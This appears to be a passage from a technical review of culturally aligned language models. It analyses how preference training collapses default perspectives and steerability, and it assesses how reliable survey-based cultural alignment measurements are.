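A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger pressure from the reward. (Some papers put $\beta$ where $1/\beta$ is here, which reverses its meaning.)

Suppose a question allows two perspectives, A and B, and every answer from A earns $D$ more reward than every answer from B. The base model takes perspective A with probability $a$, and the trained model takes it with probability $p$. Leaving out a constant, the objective becomes

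$$pD - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[p\log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a}\right]$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero:

$$D = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}\right]$$

Rearranging gives the odds of A against B:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{\beta D}$$

Training multiplies the base model's odds by $e^{\beta D}$, where $D$ is the reward gap. With $\beta = 5$ and a gap of 0.5, the factor is $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, which turns an even split into about 92 to 8. With $\beta = 10$, the factor is about 148, and the split becomes 99.3 to 0.7. In the experiments, the reward models' median gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 when all the preferences in the data agreed.

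Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. In their example, raters prefer one answer by 51% to 49%. With no penalty, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the outcome depends on $\beta$. In the usual reward model, the raters' odds equal $e^D$, so a 51 to 49 majority corresponds to a reward gap $D$ of only 0.04. At $\beta = 50$, that gap turns an even split into about 88 to 12.

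Collapse can occur even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly and $\beta$ is 1, because the trained model inherits the base model's leaning. If raters prefer A by 60 to 40 and the base model favours it by 80 to 20, the trained model's odds of choosing A are $1.5 \times 4 = 6$, or about 86 to 14. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for varied answers, so that the optimal model matches the raters' proportions. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

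The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it explains default collapse but not steerability loss. Adding the instruction "put flexibility first" to a question makes it a different prompt, and the training included only questions without the instruction. In principle, a model could collapse completely on neutral prompts and stay fully steerable. In experiments, however, steerability also falls, which shows that training on neutral prompts affects the model's behaviour on prompts with instructions.

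### DPO and RLHF at different strengths

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini give the best evidence that a strong default needn't make a model much harder to steer, at least if training keeps it close enough to the original model. Defaults collapsed almost completely at every $\beta$ tested, but steerability ended above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and below 25% at $\beta = 20$.

With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the share of questions on which the model chose the trained pole by default rose from 52% at $\beta = 5$ to 92% at $\beta = 1000$. Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At the strongest setting, the share reached 93% with a 75 to 25 majority, about the same as with unanimous raters, and 70% even with a 55 to 45 majority. The reward models trained on the 75 to 25 data scored the majority's pole higher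 on nearly all questions, so the minority's preferences had mostly disappeared before the language model's training began.

The effect of $\beta$ on steerability is less clear for RLHF. In the multiple-choice test, steerability fell faster at higher $\beta$. In free-form answers, it fell in every run, but the final models were less steerable at $\beta = 10$ (4.31 on the seven-point scale) than at $\beta = 1000$ (5.38). The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable for RLHF. At $\beta = 10$, the final models gave the two answer letters only 13% of their probability, so the test compared two unlikely outputs. This problem doesn't explain the low steerability after SFT, which was also below 1% in the six runs that still put at least 80% of their probability on the letters.

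Ordinary preference data may change a model's default positions much less than these one-sided data did. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the default positions of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during training. SFT set these positions early, even with general-purpose data. Llama-3-3B became more neutral on immigration after SFT on real chat logs and more supportive after SFT on synthetic instructions. Later preference training on two popular datasets changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected replies took similar positions and mostly differed in style.

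Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs in which one reply supports a position and the other opposes it. DPO on these pairs strongly amplified positions that SFT had already made common, but moved the model only partway toward positions it rarely took. PPO barely moved the model in either direction at their usual penalty, but moved it further when they weakened the penalty. They measured only the model's default positions, so their results don't show what happened to steerability. The results do suggest that datasets such as PLURAL, whose pairs deliberately take opposite sides, can change a model's values much more than ordinary preference data.

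### Adding a target for how often each perspective appears

Weaker training would limit the collapse, but it would also weaken whatever else the reward is meant to improve. Dierking and colleagues instead add a second penalty, which grows as the mix of perspectives in the model's answers moves away from a target that the developer chooses. In the example with two perspectives, let $t$ be the target share of A, and let $\eta$ play the same role for the new penalty that $\beta$ plays for the old one. The condition for the maximum gains a term:

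$$D = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}\right] + \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

Solving for the logarithm of the odds gives a weighted average of two terms, one from the base model and one from the target:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-w)\log\frac{a}{1-a} + w\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} + \eta D\right], \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the weight $w$ approaches 1 and only the term in brackets remains, so the odds approach

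$$\frac{t}{1-t}\,e^{\eta D}$$

As $\beta$ increases, the odds level off if the target is included and grow without limit otherwise. The table shows the share of perspective A when the gap is 0.5, $\eta$ is 1, and both the base model and the target are evenly split.

| $\beta$ | No target | With target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 61.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 62.2% |

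The limit still depends on how strong the new penalty is. With $\eta = 10$, A's share would approach 99.3%, and the target would have little effect. The penalty prevents a perspective from disappearing just because $\beta$ rises, but it doesn't guarantee the target mix. In theory, it changes only how often each perspective appears, so among answers that take perspective B, the model would still favour those with the highest reward.

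The practical version is stance-distribution matching (SDM). For each question in a batch, the program samples eight answers. If a judge model considers the question relevant to the chosen dimension, a second judge rates each answer's position from 1 to 7, and the program keeps a running count of recent ratings. An answer earns its ordinary reward plus a credit:

$$\log(\text{target share}) - \log(\text{current share})$$

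Suppose the target is for 25% of answers to score 7. If only 5% currently do, an answer that scores 7 gets a credit of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If 50% do, the credit is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The percentages are calculated across all the relevant questions together, so a model could meet the target by answering some questions entirely from one pole and others entirely from the opposite one.

Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs. In the first, they rewarded a Llama model for favouring achievement and competition, and set a target distribution for its answers on hierarchy, with a quarter at each extreme and none in the middle. The model's default probability of favouring achievement and competition rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the hierarchy target fell by 59%, from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, they rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism.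 The divergence from that target fell by only 40%, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many of the questions about individualism also involve indulgence, so the two goals conflicted.

These runs suggest that a developer can shift a model strongly on one dimension without losing control of another. But the same judge guided the training and measured the result, and the researchers didn't test whether SDM, which targets only default answers, preserves steerability.

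### What this means for culture-specific models

A culture-specific model resembles these one-sided models if its training data contain only one answer to each question. An Egyptian model that learns only Egypt's majority answers may become hard to steer toward Swedish values. This matters little if a Swedish model is available, or if the developer can unload the Egyptian adapter to restore the original model.

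Steering within the country is more of a concern. An Egyptian user may want to know what a secular student in Cairo would think about whether men should have more right to scarce jobs. If the Egyptian model can no longer argue against the majority, loading another country's weights won't fix this. Judging by the results for disagreeing raters, the problem is more likely with reward-based training, because a country that splits 75 to 25 could end up with a model that behaves almost as if everyone agreed.

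Every run trained a model toward one pole, and only the RLHF runs with simulated disagreement included contrary examples, so the experiment doesn't show that cultural training in general reduces steerability. Real countries fall somewhere between the poles, and a dataset like PLURAL, which draws on individual respondents, includes people who disagree with one another. PLURAL's country models lost much of their distinctiveness, but that is a different effect, since they became more alike while the models in this experiment moved to opposite extremes.

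Another difference is that these models learned one-sided answers to prompts that named no perspective, whereas many cultural methods name the country in every training prompt. A model trained that way might apply what it learns only to prompts that name that country, but these experiments did not test this.

The results apply least to joint models. Learning to choose between different cultures' answers according to the prompt is closer to the recognition training that restored steerability than to the one-sided training that destroyed it. Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many people's differing answers, also left steerability roughly where it was in the pretrained models. It is therefore plausible that training on contrasting cultures protects steerability, but testing this directly would require giving a joint model and a culture-specific model the same pairs of opposing instructions.

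## How far the measurements can be trusted

Much of the evidence that cultural training works consists of gains of a few points on a survey score. Such a gain means little if listing the answer options in reverse would change the score by as much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind these scores:

- stability, that the score reflects the model and not the format of the questions;
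- extrapolability, that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others;
- steerability, that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. None of the five had any cultural training, and newer models have since replaced them all.

### Changes of format

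In the first stability test, the models answered 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four options. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Both changes shifted the answers, often by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They use that figure, one standard deviation, as a benchmark for how much people's answers differ between countries.

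A shift of this size would matter for the training studies. An extra error of 0.114 per question, unrelated to the model's existing errors, would lower a cultural alignment score of 66.2 to about 64.3. That drop is larger than the 1.07 points that CultureSPA's basic training added to the score.

The second test examined whether preferences showed up in behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters under different conditions. The effects below are differences in average ratings, on a scale that apparently runs from −1 to 1.

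| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Role of manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons or not | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

Role and reasons both had their largest effects on long-term versus short-term orientation. In Khan and colleagues' study, the manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", but the other two roles have no such description. A manager like that might reasonably prefer a letter about long-term goals, so the change of role may be less trivial than Khan and colleagues say.

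Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. When GPT-4o had to say whose life it would rather save, it favoured some nationalities over others, but when it was given a neutral option, it chose that every time. CDEval and other two-option tests have no neutral option.

Newer work confirms that the problem is common, though not universal. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, without naming a country. For each model and question, they compared the noise with the differences between models:

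$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio adds the standard deviation of the answers over repeated runs to the standard deviation over wordings, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. It was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs. The median was 1.14 for GPT-4o and 0 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily answer more consistently.

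$\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures differences between models, not between countries, so the ratio of noise to $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ also rises when the models agree with each other. For a trained model, dividing the noise by the change that training produced would make more sense.

As with CultureLLM, training may raise a model's score just by making it answer questions it previously refused. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in many training studies, refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings.

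The measured difference between a model's answers and people's also depends on how the answers are drawn from the model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had Mistral-7B reason before answering and compared its answers with those of Americans. With sampled answers, the mean squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When the model always produced its most likely text, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

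Libovický also checked whether answers correlate as they do in people, for example whether a run that gives religious answers also gives traditional answers about the family. The setting with the best average match did badly on this check. Its pattern of correlations differed from the American one by 1.62, while the patterns of any two countries in the study differed by at most 0.95.

### Predicting one value from another

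To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, 13 per model. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping only slightly better than chance.

The same was true of the real countries' scores. The result therefore reflects cultures more than language models, since a country's position on one or two dimensions poorly predicts its position on the others. The models' figures are also harder to interpret because each model covered different countries, so some groups may reflect which model gave the answers.

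### Steering by prompt

In the third test, the models answered the 180 questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. Khan and colleagues used a hand-written prompt and one that the program DSPy had optimised on half of the human data. They divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people of different countries. The ratio was 6.14 with the hand-written prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. They conclude that people from another country are a better proxy for a culture than a model prompted to represent it.

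The optimised result is better than it sounds. Each country's answers are presumably averages, while a model picks one option, and even a real person's answers are usually some way from their country's average. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 and country averages one of 0.114, a randomly chosen person would score about $0.3/(0.114\sqrt{2}) \approx 1.9$ against their own country, roughly the same as the optimised models.

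The figure of 6.14 is harder to explain. By the same benchmark, the models would have missed by nearly the full width of the scale on a typical question, whereas random answers would miss by only about 0.4. Perhaps the paper's two numbers measure differences between countries in different ways, or some scales were reversed in scoring.

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, had more success with DSPy. On five open-weight models, its prompts brought answers closer to the target country's than hand-written prompts did in most settings. However, they measured closeness as distance on a two-dimensional map built from ten questions, and optimised the prompts to reduce that same distance. Reducing it is much easier than matching 180 separate answers.

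### Which results apply to trained models

The extrapolation result is about human cultures, so it also applies to trained models. If a model has learned to reproduce Egyptian views on gender roles, that doesn't show that it can reproduce Egyptian views on thrift.

Some of this instability probably remains after cultural training. Training on one format may make answers steadier in that format and less reliable in others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, for example, Llama lost nearly all its steerability on multiple-choice questions but much less in free text. The closest case to cultural training in the stability tests above is AceGPT-7B, one of Nguyen and Ahmad's 12 models, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. Its median noise-to-signal ratio was 0.93, near the overall median of 0.87. But the study didn't test the same model before that training, so it can't show whether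 cultural training makes answers more or less stable.

The poor steering results apply only to models that were prompted, without cultural training. That training is meant to make models easier to steer, and these results can't show whether it does.

### A model that ignores the country

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' average scores for the countries were very similar, and near the middle of almost every dimension. The countries' real scores are much further apart.

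A model like this can still have a low error for countries that are close to the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's real distance from that average by the model's error:

$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d}\left|g_d - \bar g_d\right|}{\text{model's average error}}$$

Here $g_d$ is the country's real score on dimension $d$, and $\bar g_d$ is the average over all the countries. A higher ratio is better.

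Suppose the global average is 50 on every dimension, country A is typically 5 points away from it, and country B is 25 points away. One model always answers 50, and another adapts imperfectly to each country.

| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50 | 5 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapts to the country | 6 | 15 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The model that ignores the country looks better when judged only by its error on country A. Its ratio is exactly 1 for every country, so 1 is a natural pass mark.

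The models' typical answers beat always giving the global average for only five of the 20 countries, the ones with ratios above 1: the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), and India and Spain (both 1.02). Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, at 0.59. India had the lowest raw error, but mainly because its real scores are close to the global average.

(This follows from the published equation. The paper's text sometimes describes the numerator as the model's own distance from the average, in which case a model that never adapts would score zero.)

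### Flattening and caricature

Models can misjudge the differences between countries in either direction. Flattening makes countries too similar, and caricature makes them too different. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both with one number. For each question $q$, they average the countries' answer distributions $p_{c,q}$ to get a centre $\bar p_q$. Cultural divergence (CD) is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the countries from that centre, and cultural divergence preservation (CDP) compares the model's figure with the human one:

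$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q,c}\text{JSD}(p_{c,q}, \bar p_q), \qquad \text{CDP} = \frac{\text{CD}_{\text{model}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature.

If two countries split 55/45 and 95/5 on a statement, their centre is 75/25 and their CD is 0.047. A model that gives 70/30 and 80/20 has a CD of 0.0024, so its CDP is about 5%. The model kept a quarter of the real gap, but its CDP is much smaller than that because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference.

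Chae and colleagues simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four models and three kinds of prompt. They used six WVS questions for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three.

| Prompt | CDP |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| Short persona, expanded into a character profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed profile of demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

Taking square roots shows that the country-only prompt exaggerated differences by a factor of very roughly 1.4 to 2.2, and that the detailed profiles shrank them to 37–77% of their real size.

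Ordinary distance measures gave different results from CDP. On the WVS questions, Qwen3.5-27B's answers were 0.247 from the human distributions with the country-only prompt and 0.085 with detailed profiles. By this measure the detailed profiles look much better, although their CDP was only 27%. A model that gave every country the true six-country average would be only 0.022 from the human distributions, closer than any real result in the study, even though it would erase all differences between countries.

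The program drew attributes such as religion and political leaning without regard to country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans had much the same mix of beliefs. The study therefore doesn't show that detail in itself reduces the differences between countries. Matching those attributes to each country might preserve more of the differences.

The caricature may partly come from too little variety in the model's answers for each country. If two countries split 55/45 and 45/55 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer produces 100/0 and 0/100. The measure would count this as extreme caricature even though the model has both majorities right. Models trained only on majority answers could therefore exaggerate differences between countries whose majorities disagree on a question and erase differences where the majorities agree.

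CDP also doesn't measure direction, so in the two-country example, a model that swapped the countries' answers would still score 100%. Chae and colleagues suggest adding a check on whether the model ranks countries in the right order.

### Dilemmas on the Inglehart–Welzel axes

The map on which Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It has two axes, and the usual version for language models uses five survey questions for each:

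- Traditional against secular-rational values, based on the importance of God, obedience or independence in children, abortion, national pride and respect for authority.
- Survival against self-expression values, based on priority for security or self-expression, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust in other people.

Models often refuse direct questions about values or choose the middle of the scale. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned these questions into dilemmas at work, in the family and in legal settings. In one, the model has to decide whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, rather than say how important religion is. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B", so a polite refusal didn't hide its preference.

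The dilemmas were also checked with 65 Vietnamese people. For six of the ten topics, people's answers to the survey question were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas. One of those six, trust, had a negative correlation (−0.30), so only five topics worked as intended. A dilemma may not measure the same thing as the survey question it came from.

Dang and colleagues then used activation steering to move three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They ran each training dilemma through the model with each of its two options and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations. This gave a direction $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ at four layers:

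$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction contains no information about any country, and only the strength $\alpha$ depends on the target. The method resembles PAlign's activation shifts in this respect, but it acts on whole layers instead of single attention heads.

Pushing a model along one axis also moved it along the other. The entanglement ratio measures how much:

$$E = \frac{|\text{shift on the other axis}|}{|\text{shift on the intended axis}|}$$

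The average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a prompt with a profile of the country lowered it to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74.

Countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect this connection. That is plausible, but the models seem to exaggerate it. If countries vary equally on both axes, a country one unit further along one axis should be about 0.47 units further along the other on average, and most of the models' ratios were well above that. One axis also explains only about 22% of the variance between countries on the other ($0.474^2$), so a model that always moves along both will misplace many countries.

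Adding steering to the profile brought models closer to their targets than the profile alone. Qwen started 3.59 units from India on the map, and was 2.40 units away with the profile and 0.63 with both. But the profile summarises India's answers to the same ten questions that define the map, and the researchers chose $\alpha$ to minimise the distance to India on other dilemmas. The result therefore shows that they could move the model to a known point, but doesn't show that it had learned Indian values more generally.

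The profiles may also contain a coding error. The Danish profile describes someone who is "Not very happy" and the Mexican one describes someone who is "Not at all happy", so the happiness scale looks reversed.

All these results come from prompting and activation steering. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning also entangles the axes, for example whether training a model on attitudes to abortion changes its answers about trust.

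### Checks for a trained model

Five checks would deal with most of these problems. The table shows which checks each of the main training studies made. A dash means the study's main results don't include the check.

| Study | Reworded or reordered questions | New topics or questions | Second instrument | Prompted baseline | Separation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureSPA | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
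| CultureLLM | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| CulturePark | – | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – |
| CultureBank | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
| PAlign | – | – | Partly | Yes | Partly (people) |
| Value injection | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| PLURAL | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CultureRL | – | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – |
| Simulated conversations (CLCA) | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Word associations (ALIGN) | – | Yes | – | – | Partly |
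| SubPOP | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (US groups) |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposing values only |

Rewording the questions and reordering the answer options are the easiest checks to run, but they are also the least common. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* reordered the options, and CLCA's developers translated their questions. A training study could ask the model each test question in, say, ten wordings before and after training, and report whether the gain is larger than the variation between wordings. The wordings have to keep the question's meaning. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the least reliable of their ten.

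Most studies tested models on new topics or questions in some form. The exceptions are CultureSPA, which generated its training questions from its test questions, and PAlign, whose test items closely resemble the ones the model was given.

A second instrument is most useful if it comes from a separate source, as PLURAL's GLOBE dilemmas did. CultureLLM's moderation tests are also separate from its survey data, but they don't measure values.

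A prompted baseline should use the best prompt available, but the prompts used as baselines for PLURAL and CultureLLM were weak. Wedgwood and colleagues got their best results from three of four models by asking them to predict someone's answer, so the baselines should include a prompt worded that way.

Measurements of separation between countries need the most care, because both distance and CDP can mislead. Cao and colleagues' control, which puts the wrong country in the prompt, is a good test for joint models. The equivalent for culture-specific models is to score each one against the other countries' answers.

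Tests should include some countries that resemble each other. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, asking for predictions helped most for countries far from the English-speaking defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the same request moved Qwen3-235B's answers further from the real ones. A test that compares only Egypt with Sweden would miss this loss of accuracy.
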